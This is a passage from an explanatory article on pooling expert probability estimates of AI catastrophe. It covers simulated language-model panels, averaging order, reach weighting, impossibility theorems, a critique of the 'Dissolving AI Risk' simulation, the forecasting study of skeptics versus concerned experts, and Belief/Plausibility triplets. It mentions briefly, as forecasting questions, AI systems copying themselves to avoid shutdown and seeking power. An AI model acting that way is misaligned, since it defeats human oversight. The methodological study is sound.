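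The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation between the width of a person's range and their distance from the group's mean varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Giving more weight to the experts with high correlations would reward deference to the group, and Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could be far from the truth.

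### Panels of language models

Because experts are scarce and slow, some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives one model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert makes an estimate with reasons, another instance of the model summarizes the answers, and the experts then revise their estimates.

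To test accuracy, the researchers hid one AI system's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other systems. The panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

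The simulated panels also came fairly close to human ones. GPT-5.1's estimates of how likely someone would be to develop malware with AI help differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average. Two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. In Murray and colleagues' comparison, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and because the risk model multiplies these factors, their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human ones.

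A simulated panel should not count as several people. In Lorenz and Fritz's replication of the ransomware study, first-round answers from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and by 0.5 after discussion. Answers from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after discussion. Five roles on one model should therefore count as little more than one opinion, and using a second model adds more than adding more roles.

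Success on these tests also doesn't show that the models can forecast AI catastrophe. The models mostly filled in a missing value in a table of known results, and their estimates differed most from humans' on open-ended quantities and distant dates. When the researchers repeated an expert study of sea levels, the models' median for 2050 under high warming was about 65 millimeters, while the human median was 120. The models' training data probably also includes Carlsmith's report and many articles about it, so their estimates may repeat numbers that the compiler has already counted. A compiler can use a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before asking people. In the ransomware study, for example, the models' written reasoning confused the average payment per attack with the average among victims who paid, and rewording the question removed most of the discrepancy. In the forecast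 itself, each model should have at most one row, with no weight in the main result.

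## Averaging each branch or averaging whole trees

The pooled results for the ten people with complete answers came from multiplying each person's six numbers and then pooling the ten totals. A compiler could also pool the ten answers to each premise and then multiply the six results. Many people would find this more natural, because it produces a single tree with one number at each node. But the order changes the answer:

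| Pooling rule | Pool each premise, then multiply | Multiply each person's answers, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Median | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Log-odds pool | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Pooling the premises first, instead of averaging whole trees, roughly halves the forecast with means, doubles it with medians and triples it with log-odds. Only the geometric mean of probabilities gives the same answer both ways, because it is based entirely on multiplication. However, the probabilities it gives for an event happening and not happening don't add up to 100%.

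### Where the difference comes from

For means, two nodes are enough to show the reason. Let xᵢ be person *i*'s probability for the first event, and yᵢ their probability for the second event given the first. Write each answer as the group's mean plus that person's deviation from it, so that xᵢ = x̄ + dᵢ and yᵢ = ȳ + eᵢ. The person's total is then:

xᵢyᵢ = x̄ȳ + x̄eᵢ + ȳdᵢ + dᵢeᵢ

Across the group, the deviations for each question add up to zero, so the two middle terms disappear from the average:

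mean of xᵢyᵢ = x̄ȳ + mean of dᵢeᵢ

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if people who give a high answer to one question tend to give a high answer to the other. It doesn't measure whether the events themselves are related, which the conditional probabilities already account for.

The running totals for the ten people show where the gap opens up:

| Up to and including | Product of the mean answers | Mean of each person's product |
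|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Incentives | 42.6% | 40.9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 21.7% | 24.1% |
| High-impact failures | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| Disempowerment | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| Catastrophe | 5.6% | 10.6% |

The covariance between timelines and incentives is slightly negative, partly because Thorstad and Anonymous 1 expected APS systems to be feasible but doubted that there would be strong incentives to build them. On the later premises, people who are pessimistic about one tend to be pessimistic about the others. The gap between the two results grows most at disempowerment, to which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 95% and 80% after already giving high answers to the earlier premises. With only ten people, one person can change the covariance a lot. Without Kokotajlo, the two results are 4.2% and 6.9%.

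With medians, the two methods differ for another reason. At least half of the ten people answered at or above the median on each premise, but they weren't the same people each time. The medians multiply to 8.9%, and only four of the ten people have totals that high.

Averaging each premise also makes the forecast depend on how finely the compiler divides the argument. Suppose the compiler merges the last three premises into one question and uses the product of each person's three answers as their answer to it. Multiplying the averages now gives 6.4% instead of 5.6%. Merging the first three premises as well gives 7.0%, and merging everything into one question gives 10.6%, even though nobody has changed their estimates. This is a form of the multiple-stage fallacy that can affect a group even if every member is coherent.

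Multiplying branch averages also lets the compiler steer the result. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, call this agenda manipulation and point out that a group can prevent it by making its probability for an event depend only on its members' probabilities for that event. Averaging the experts' totals meets this condition for the final outcome, but multiplying branch averages does not.

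### Weighting answers by reach probability

A compiler can have one number at each node and still get 10.6%. If the group's probability for every path is the weighted mean of its members' probabilities, then its conditional probability for B given A has to be:

P(B | A) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(A) Pᵢ(B | A) / Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(A)

Here wᵢ is person i's ordinary weight and Pᵢ(A) is their reach probability for the question about B. So a person's answer counts for more at a node if they think the world is likely to reach it.

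Take disempowerment, with equal ordinary weights. The reach probability is the product of each person's first four answers:

| Person | Reach probability | Share of the weight | Answer on disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 46.8% | 29.4% | 95% |
| Lifland | 39.5% | 24.9% | 80% |
| Levinstein | 25.4% | 16.0% | 50% |
| Nanda | 14.3% | 9.0% | 64% |
| Carlsmith | 13.5% | 8.5% | 40% |
| Tarsney | 8.8% | 5.5% | 50% |
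| Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Anonymous 1 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Garfinkel | 1.8% | 1.1% | 30% |
| Thorstad | 0.0045% | 0.003% | 0.5% |

The weighted mean is 70.8%, compared with an ordinary mean of 52.0%. The weighted means for all six nodes are 62.2%, 65.8%, 58.8%, 66.0%, 70.8% and 94.0%, and their product is 10.6%.

Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2013), in *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*, describe a situation in which weighting by reach is correct. Several doctors have each treated different patients and remember only how often things happened. Suppose two doctors have seen 100 patients each. Eighty of the first doctor's patients had an infection, and 40 of those developed a complication. Twenty of the second doctor's patients had the infection, and two of those developed the complication. The doctors would estimate the risk of the complication, given the infection,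 at 50% and 10%. The ordinary mean is 30%, but their combined records show 42 complications in 100 infections. Weighting by reach gives the correct 42% because it gives less weight to the second doctor, who has seen far fewer infections.

Carlsmith's reviewers have no such records, and someone who thinks APS systems are likely hasn't thereby learned more about what they would do. A better reason to use the formula in their case is that it keeps the group's forecasts consistent as events unfold. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, show how a group can lose money for certain without that consistency. A company's board has two equal camps. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other camp has the opposite view. Everyone agrees that the two outcomes are independent. The board bets according to its members' average probability:

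1. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both camps put the chance of that at 5/9, so the expected payment is about $20,560 and the board accepts.
2. The anvil factory fails. The broker now offers a bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The camps' average probability is 1/2, so the expected payment is $18,500 and the board accepts again.

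The board has spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens to the balloon factory. The broker has a similar second bet ready in case the anvil factory succeeds.

Reach weighting would have prevented the loss. The camp that doubted the anvil factory had given its failure a 2/3 chance and the other camp had given it 1/3, so the doubters should now have twice as much weight. The doubters think the balloon factory will probably succeed. The group's probability that it fails is therefore 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the expected payment is about $16,400, so the board would have declined.

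Averaging each factory's chances separately from the start would also have avoided the loss. Both averages are 1/2, which makes the chance of exactly one success 1/2, so the board would have refused the first bet. The loss comes from averaging the members' probabilities of exactly one success for one decision and their probabilities for each factory for the next. But averaging by factory would make the board act on a 1/2 probability of exactly one success when every member believes it is 5/9.

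Reach weighting gives people who doubt the early premises less influence on later questions. Wallace gave timelines only 10%, so he would have little influence on the pooled answer about disempowerment, even if he understood that question better than anyone. The weighted figure of 70.8% is the right one to multiply, but it is a poor summary of what the ten people think about disempowerment. A compiler who publishes a tree should show both the weighted figure and the ordinary mean, and explain why they differ.

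### Limits on any pooling rule

Someone might hope to find a cleverer formula that works separately at each node and avoids all these problems. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, prove that there isn't one. No rule that pools within each node can meet all of the following conditions:

- If everyone agrees about everything, the group agrees with them.
- No single person's opinion always decides the result.
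- The result depends only on what people believe, and not on the order in which the tree lists the events.

Their example has two people and two events, A and B:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| P(B given A) | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| P(B given not A) | 60% | 30% | 45% |

Multiplying the means gives a probability of 50% × 60% = 30.0% that both events happen. If the compiler asks about B first, Person 1, with the same beliefs, would give B a probability of 56%, and A given B 14.3%. Person 2 would give 70% and 91.4%. The means are then 63% and 52.9%, which multiply to 33.3%. Whichever event the compiler asks about first, the two people's own probabilities that both events happen are 8% and 64%, which average 36%. Reach weighting also gives 36% in both orders. This is consistent with the theorem because reach weighting uses people's answers to earlier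 questions as well as the one at the node.

The third condition may not matter much for Carlsmith's premises, because everyone can agree to keep his order. It would be strange to ask about disempowerment before asking whether the systems are feasible. The condition matters more in a network where the order is arbitrary, such as one that includes both government competence and public concern.

Pennock and Wellman's other main result is that, under fairly mild conditions, no pooling rule can preserve every independence between events that the whole group accepts. Suppose one person gives two events 50% each, another gives them 80% and 60%, and both people consider the events independent. The mean probability that both events happen is 36.5%, but the means for the separate events, 65% and 55%, multiply to 35.75%. The events are therefore slightly related in the pooled forecast, although neither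 person thinks they are.

The log-odds approach keeps some shared beliefs about independence if the compiler applies it to complete paths, by taking the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each path and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In general, it keeps a shared belief that, once you know the events directly linked to a particular event, learning about the rest of the tree wouldn't change your estimate of that event's probability. For example, everyone might agree that the tree consists of two unrelated events, a chain in which each event depends only on the one before, or one cause with several otherwise unrelated effects.

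Taking the geometric mean of whole trees doesn't generally keep two causes independent when they share an effect. Suppose everyone agrees that how hard alignment is has no relation to how competent governments are, but that both affect the chance of a catastrophe. If people disagree strongly about what would happen when alignment is hard and governments are competent, the geometric mean gives a low value to every path with that combination. After rescaling, the combination is less likely than it should be, so the two causes are no longer independent.

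The same thing happens with Carlsmith's six premises. The premises allow seven outcomes, one for each premise that could be the first to fail and one in which all six are true. Pooling people's probabilities for the seven outcomes this way gives a 2.0% chance that all the premises are true, compared with 1.5% from pooling the totals and 4.7% from pooling each premise. It also gives the timelines premise a probability of 53%, while the log-odds pool of the ten answers about timelines is 64%. The figure is lower because people disagree about what would happen after APS systems became feasible, which is no reason to think such systems are less likely to become feasible.

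If experts agree that two events are independent but their combined forecast makes the events related, the problem is often less serious than it sounds. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska give an example in which two sources see six cases each. In the first source's cases, B happens half the time whether or not A does, and in the second's, two thirds of the time whether or not A does. Both sources conclude that A and B are independent. But in all twelve cases together, B happens 60% of the time with A and 57% without it, so the events are related.

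### Premises or conclusion?

Committees that vote yes or no have a version of the same problem. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, describe a university department that should give someone tenure only if they are good at both teaching and research. Suppose one member thinks the candidate is good at both, another approves only of the teaching, and a third approves only of the research. If the department votes on teaching and research separately, each gets a majority, so the candidate gets tenure. A direct vote on tenure fails two to one.

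Bovens and Rabinowicz ask which procedure is more likely to reach the correct decision. In their model, members vote independently and each has the same chance of being right about each quality. Suppose that chance is 60%, and half of all candidates are good at teaching and half at research, with no connection between the two. The model then gives these chances of a correct decision:

| Size of committee | Vote on each quality | Vote on tenure |
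|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

A large committee does much better by voting on the premises, because the majority is almost certainly right about each one. If members vote directly on tenure, a fully qualified candidate usually loses, since each member has only a 36% chance of recognizing both qualities. The direct vote can do better in a small committee with unreliable members, especially if few candidates deserve tenure, because it more often rejects a bad candidate for the wrong reasons. If the committee also has to be right about the reasons, voting on the premises is always at least as good. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) reach a similar conclusion in a more general model, but warn that voting on the premises can be hard to put into practice. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, find that voting on the premises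 also makes better use of the evidence when rational voters share a goal, but that the gain is limited.

This only modestly supports averaging Carlsmith's premises. A yes-or-no vote discards each member's confidence, whereas a person's total probability reflects their confidence in every premise. The model also assumes that someone's mistakes about teaching are unrelated to their mistakes about research. If the same were true of the reviewers' answers about AI, the covariances would be close to zero, and averaging before or after multiplying would give similar means. Averaging each premise first would then be a sensible way to reduce random errors.

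Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, make the case for pooling probabilities for the premises first. People usually work out the probability of "rain and heat" from the probabilities of rain and of heat, and a group could do the same. It would pool its members' probabilities for the basic events, then calculate the probabilities of combinations using an estimate of how the basic events are correlated. The group could then give reasons for its conclusion. Dietrich and List also note that agreement about a conclusion can be spurious if people reach it from incompatible premises.

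Wallace and the anonymous engineer, for example, both gave the whole argument a probability of 2%, Wallace because of timelines and the engineer because of high-impact failures. Their answers to the first five premises, which end with the permanent disempowerment of humanity, multiply to 1.7% for Wallace and 3.2% for the engineer. Averaging their answers to each premise gives 50%, 65%, 55%, 52.5% and 82.5%, which multiply to 7.7%, more than twice either person's own figure.

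Someone who favors averaging the premises could defend the 7.7% by arguing that each person's low total depends on a claim the other rejects, and that if both claims are wrong, the danger is much greater than either of them thinks. But each person's answers may fit together for a reason. Wallace suspects that nobody will work out how to build APS systems without also learning a lot about their goals, so his late timelines and his relative optimism about alignment come from the same idea. Combining half of his view with half of the engineer's produces a position neither would defend. This objection seems stronger when applied to Carlsmith's reviewers, most of whom answered from a general picture of how AI development will go.

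### Which order to use

If everyone has answered every question, the compiler should multiply each person's answers together first and then pool the products. This preserves the connections between a person's answers, and nobody can change the pooled estimate by splitting a premise in two.

Keeping each person's tree separate also preserves information about disagreement. *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions* (Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen, 2018) compared the two methods using a 49-node network about how people find their way around airports, with answers from 99 travelers. Averaging within each node gave an 80.6% chance that a traveler finds the way effectively, while averaging the results of 99 separate networks gave 75.2%. For one of the causes, human factors such as spatial skills and anxiety, the figures were 80.3% and 70.8%. A compiler therefore can't assume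 that averaging within nodes always lowers a forecast. The study doesn't show which figures were more accurate, but the separate networks showed how widely opinions varied and allowed comparisons between groups of travelers. Their main disadvantage was the extra work of updating 99 networks, though the equivalent work is trivial in a spreadsheet with six premises.

If some people have answered only a few questions, the compiler should keep the complete rows and use the partial answers to adjust them. Suppose a panel of economists answers only the question about incentives, and its pooled answer is 60%. Replacing the incentives answer in all ten rows with 60%, then multiplying across each row and averaging the products, gives 8.0%. Giving equal weight to the panel's answer and each person's own answer at that node gives 9.3%. Either way, the rest of each person's answers stay together. The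 economists must have answered the same conditional question, and the method assumes that their 60% applies equally well to someone who expects APS systems soon and someone who expects them late.

A person who has answered only the final question should be included in the average of final probabilities, as long as their estimate covers the same outcome. Their estimate can't be reliably divided among the premises, because someone who says 5% could be doubtful about timelines or sure that alignment will be easy. Averaging each premise separately would exclude this person, which could bias the forecast if people with strong views are less willing to work through the premises.

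Pooling each node separately makes the most sense when different people are experts on different questions. Suppose an engineer gives an 80% chance that a dangerous system is feasible but knows little about politics, and guesses 50% for the chance that governments would fail to control it. A political scientist guesses 50% for feasibility and gives a 20% chance that governments would fail. Multiplying each person's answers gives 40% and 10%, which average to 25%, but half of the numbers behind that average are guesses. Using only the engineer's answer on feasibility and the political scientist's answer on governments gives 80% × 20% = 16%.

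Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, develop a general method for groups like this. The members agree on a diagram of what depends on what, including the order of the questions. They then pool their conditional probabilities at each node with a version of the log-odds pool, in which each member's weight can change from node to node. A member's weight on a later question can also depend on the answer to an earlier one. For example, a specialist in military AI could get more weight on disempowerment if the systems turn out to be weapons. Pennock and Wellman's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the group no longer requires that the order of the questions make no difference.

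The compiler needs a reason for the weights that doesn't depend on the experts' answers. Someone who can choose different experts for each of six premises has six chances to push the final estimate up or down. Carlsmith's reviewers come from different fields, but nobody tested them on separate premises, so there is little basis for using one reviewer's estimate for the chance of disempowerment and another's for the difficulty of alignment.

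## Showing disagreement and ignorance in the result

The ten complete sets of answers on Carlsmith's argument average 10.6%. But only three people gave answers that multiply to more than 10%, and four gave answers that multiply to less than 3%. A reader who sees only the average can't tell this group apart from ten people who all said about 10%. So the compiler should also show how widely the experts disagree and how much is unknown to all of them.

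### Simulating the tree

A simulation carries the spread of opinion through to the final outcome:

1. For each node, collect the values its probability could take, such as the experts' answers.
2. Draw one value at random for each node.
3. Calculate the probability of the final outcome from these values.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and report the median, the mean and a range, such as the one that contains the middle 90%.

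The draws can come from each node separately or from one expert's whole row of answers. Suppose Expert A gives 10% to each of three successive steps, and Expert B gives 90% to each:

| Simulated risk | How often, drawing whole rows | How often, drawing each step separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 0.9% | Never | 3/8 |
| 8.1% | Never | 3/8 |
| 72.9% | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Mean | 36.5% | 12.5% |

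Three quarters of the separate draws mix the two experts' answers into a forecast that neither holds. Drawing separately also makes extreme results look much rarer than they are among the experts. Averaging each branch before multiplying has the same problem, and it lowers the mean for the ten people who assessed Carlsmith's argument from 10.6% to 5.6%.

Whole rows are therefore better here too, and with only ten of them the compiler doesn't even need to simulate anything.

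Simulation becomes useful when each expert gives ranges. The compiler can then pick an expert at random and draw from that person's ranges. However, drawing separately for each step can make the final range too narrow. Suppose an expert gives three steps a range of 40–80% each, with every value equally likely. If the draws are independent, the middle 90% of the products runs from roughly 12% to 35%. Carlsmith's estimates depended partly on his mood, though, which could affect every premise at once. If one draw sets the position in all three ranges, the middle 90% runs from 7% to 47%.

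### "Dissolving" AI risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a much-discussed essay, simulates Carlsmith's argument by drawing the probability of each step separately, and its best estimate is only 1.6%. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, entered it in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund. The fund, a grantmaker, put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone develops AGI, and offered prizes for essays that would change its mind.

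Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where people often discuss AI risk. They estimated six probabilities adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that someone builds AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Bates drew one answer to each question at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The 1.6% is the log-odds pool of all 5,000 simulated risks, and their arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

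Bates explains the low figure by noting that high draws can't cancel out low ones. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth draw of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. This explains well why most results are low. In the example with Experts A and B, seven out of eight separate draws fall below the mean of 12.5%.

But spreading out the answers doesn't lower the mean. If X₁ to X₆ are independent draws, then:

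mean of (X₁ × X₂ × … × X₆) = mean of X₁ × mean of X₂ × … × mean of X₆

This holds however widely the answers vary. In Bates's survey, the arithmetic means for the six steps multiply to 9.74%, almost the same as the simulated mean. The simulation therefore adds no evidence for a low average. The 1.6% comes from summarizing the results with a log-odds pool, which is very sensitive to the smallest values.

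In reply to readers' questions, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own answers, which makes it possible to separate the two choices:

| | Arithmetic mean | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing each step separately | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Using each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Changing the summary moves the result by a factor of six or more, while changing how the answers are drawn moves it by a factor of less than two.

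Bates instead compares the 1.6% with 18.7% and attributes the difference to uncertainty that other forecasters had ignored. The 18.7% comes from pooling the log-odds at each step and then multiplying. Most of the drop therefore comes from multiplying before pooling, which also lowers the log-odds result for Carlsmith's ten from 4.7% to 1.5%.

### Worlds or opinions?

The dispute is partly about what the 5,000 numbers represent. Bates describes them as levels of risk in the worlds we might be living in, and concludes that we probably live in a low-risk one. On that interpretation, the overall probability has to be the arithmetic mean, by the law of total probability. One reader showed that the 1.6% is then impossible, because a 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50% contributes at least 2.5 percentage points by itself.

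Another reader used a bet to make the same point. You win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so it is 25% overall, but the log-odds pool of the two is 9%. If you get $80 for winning and pay $20 for losing, the bet is worth $5 on average. Someone who used the 9% would turn it down, expecting to lose $11.

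Bates borrowed the simulation method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. It works well there because the average number of alien civilizations is a poor guide to the chance that there are none. If a coin toss decided whether the universe got ten billion civilizations or zero, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. The numbers in the AI simulation are probabilities, so their average is the chance of catastrophe. If a coin toss decided whether the risk was 3% or 33%, that chance would be 18%.

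Bates replied that the essay was about the distribution and that the choice between means was a side issue. Bates only weakly preferred the log-odds pool, because it had a good record in combining forecasts. Bates gave the example of a neighborhood where one electrician wired some of the houses so badly that each has a 50% chance of catching fire every year, while the others have a 1% chance. A homeowner who knows only that the average risk is 10% might buy expensive insurance. It would be better to find out who did the wiring, then either replace it or stop worrying. Bates argued that funders should likewise spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. The simulations suggested that it would be most useful to investigate whether people could contain an AI that was trying to gain power.

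This is a good reason to look beyond the average, but the survey measures how much people's best guesses differ, which is the wrong kind of spread. Suppose one respondent thinks survival depends on chance events that nobody can predict, and gives catastrophe a 50% probability. Another thinks alignment is either so easy that the risk is 1% or so hard that it is 99%, has no idea which, and so also says 50%. If all 42 respondents were like the second one, the simulation would show no spread, even though every one of them was unsure whether the risk was 1% or 99%.

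If the numbers represent people's opinions rather than possible worlds, a log-odds pool is easier to defend. But then there is no reason to mix different people's answers in a single estimate, and keeping each person's answers together gives a result of 2.3%. Bates accepted that correlations between a person's answers were the strongest objection to the method, although most of these correlations were small in the survey. Extreme answers also have a large effect on the pooled result, which rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question.

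The respondents' direct estimates are another reason to doubt the 1.6% figure. Pooled by log-odds, they give 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% obtained by multiplying each person's answers and pooling the products in the same way. Bates's survey is therefore good evidence that opinions vary enormously, but it gives little support for the claim that respondents collectively put the risk at 1.6%.

### When nobody holds the average view

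Sometimes experts fall into two camps, and any single summary misrepresents both. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk, eleven of them worried and eleven skeptical, are an example. They discussed the subject for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the participants' initial estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

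| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Concerned | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |

The mean of all 22 estimates is 14.5%, almost five times the highest estimate among the skeptics and about half the average in the concerned group. The median, 3.5%, is halfway between the highest skeptic's estimate and the lowest in the concerned group, and matches nobody's estimate. With data like these, a compiler should report a number for each group and explain what divides them.

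The disagreement persisted even though the two sides had listened to each other. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and both groups could summarize the other's arguments well. Yet by the end, the skeptics' median had moved only to 0.12% and the concerned group's only to 20%. Several people in the concerned group said they had become less worried because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously, not because of anything the skeptics had said.

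The groups also mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the concerned group's median was 88%. Near-term events explained little of the gap. One of the best questions the participants found was whether, by 2030, evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

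The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, and how fast. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

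Part of the difference came from more general views. The skeptics expected change to be slow, as it usually has been. The concerned participants thought that when a more intelligent species appears, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans arrived. The concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the skeptics did, who wanted real examples of AI doing dangerous things.

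The size of the disagreement depended heavily on how the question was worded. For the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so the ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 32. When the researchers asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in well-being, the medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. A compiler who reported only the first question would make the two groups look further apart than they are on whether AI will eventually go badly.

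They may also agree more on policy than on probabilities. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

### Belief and Plausibility

The spread between experts' estimates doesn't show how much any of them knows. An expert might say 25% after studying strong evidence on both sides, or because there is hardly any evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes distinguishing these two cases.

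Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is the next roll to show a star? There are three reasonable answers:

- One side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Two sides definitely don't have one, so a star is possible on the other four. This gives 4/6, or 67%, which is the Plausibility.
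- One of the three sides you have seen has a star. If the hidden sides are similar, the probability is 1/3, or 33%.

Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, I is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence on each side:

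p = C / (C + N)

Many different triplets have the same probability. Lohn points out that [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%, the concerned group's median. The first describes an expert who knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the second describes one who knows almost nothing and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 99.7%. The skeptics and the concerned group could even have the same Belief, as with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. They would then disagree only about the strength of the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doubts this is the real explanation, because the groups also gave different arguments for expecting catastrophe.

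A compiler therefore can't recover the triplet from a published probability alone, but can do so with one more answer from the expert, if the expert accepts Lohn's formula. For example, if an expert gives a probability of 25% and a Plausibility of 70%, then N is 30%, C has to be 10% to make the probability 25%, and the remaining 60% is ignorance.

However, the formula assumes that the unknown part splits in the same proportion as the known part. Someone could just as reasonably give each hidden side of the die a 50% chance of having a star, which makes the probability 5/12, or 42%. The two methods give fairly close answers for the die, but when ignorance is very high, the rule for dividing it determines nearly all of the answer. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], splitting the ignorance equally gives 49.9% instead of 25%.

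Combining several triplets requires further choices. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance and their evidence is independent, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, two standard rules give different results. Dempster's rule discards the cases in which the experts contradict each other and rescales the others, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

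When the experts assign nothing to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same result as starting from a prior of 50% and multiplying the experts' odds. It is therefore unsuitable for Carlsmith's reviewers, who share much of their evidence. For experts who have seen the same evidence, Lohn recommends applying a version of logarithmic pooling to each part of the triplet.

These measures also become less informative over a long chain. Suppose an expert's Belief is 20% and Plausibility 90% at each of three steps, and the compiler treats them as lower and upper limits on the conditional probability, which Lohn warns is not always correct. The limits for the whole path are 0.2³ and 0.9³, or 0.8% and 73%. A range this wide may summarize the evidence accurately, but it would be compatible with almost any policy.

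### The Bayesian reply

In the Bayesian view, as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, a P(doom) estimate describes how strongly someone believes something given their evidence, not a measured frequency. Someone with little evidence can therefore still give a probability, as long as it is consistent with their other degrees of belief.

Decisions also require a judgment about the probability, even when the evidence supports only a range. Suppose a ticket costs $18 and pays $60 if Lohn's die shows a star. It is worth buying if the probability is above 30%, which lies between the Belief of 17% and the Plausibility of 67%, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy it. You still have to decide, and buying the ticket makes sense only if you are willing to act as though the probability is at least 30%. A government deciding whether to pay for a precaution against AI is in the same position.

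Ordinary probability can represent ignorance too, by showing how much an estimate would change with more information. Suppose each hidden side of the die independently has a 1/3 chance of having a star. The probability of rolling a star is then 1/3, the same as for a fully visible die with two stars. The ticket is worth $20 in both cases, for a profit of $2. But with the half-hidden die, there is an 8/27 chance that none of the hidden sides has a star. The ticket is then worth only $10, and looking before you buy would save you from an $8 loss. Looking is therefore worth about $2.37 with the half-hidden die and nothing with the fully visible one.

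This answers the claim that probability can't handle ignorance, but a single published probability still doesn't show that ignorance. Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The main benefit is clearer communication. Lohn accepts that experts have less practice with such questions, that the combination rules can give strange results, and that nobody can yet test whether the answers are more accurate than probabilities.

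For a forecast tree, the best compromise is to calculate with probabilities and also ask Lohn's two questions at each node. The answers don't need to be part of the calculation, but they would show which probabilities rest on evidence and which are close to guesses.

### A model report

A compiled forecast should give the reader enough information to see the disagreement and choose a different summary. Here is what that could look like for the ten complete sets of answers:

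| What to report | Example |
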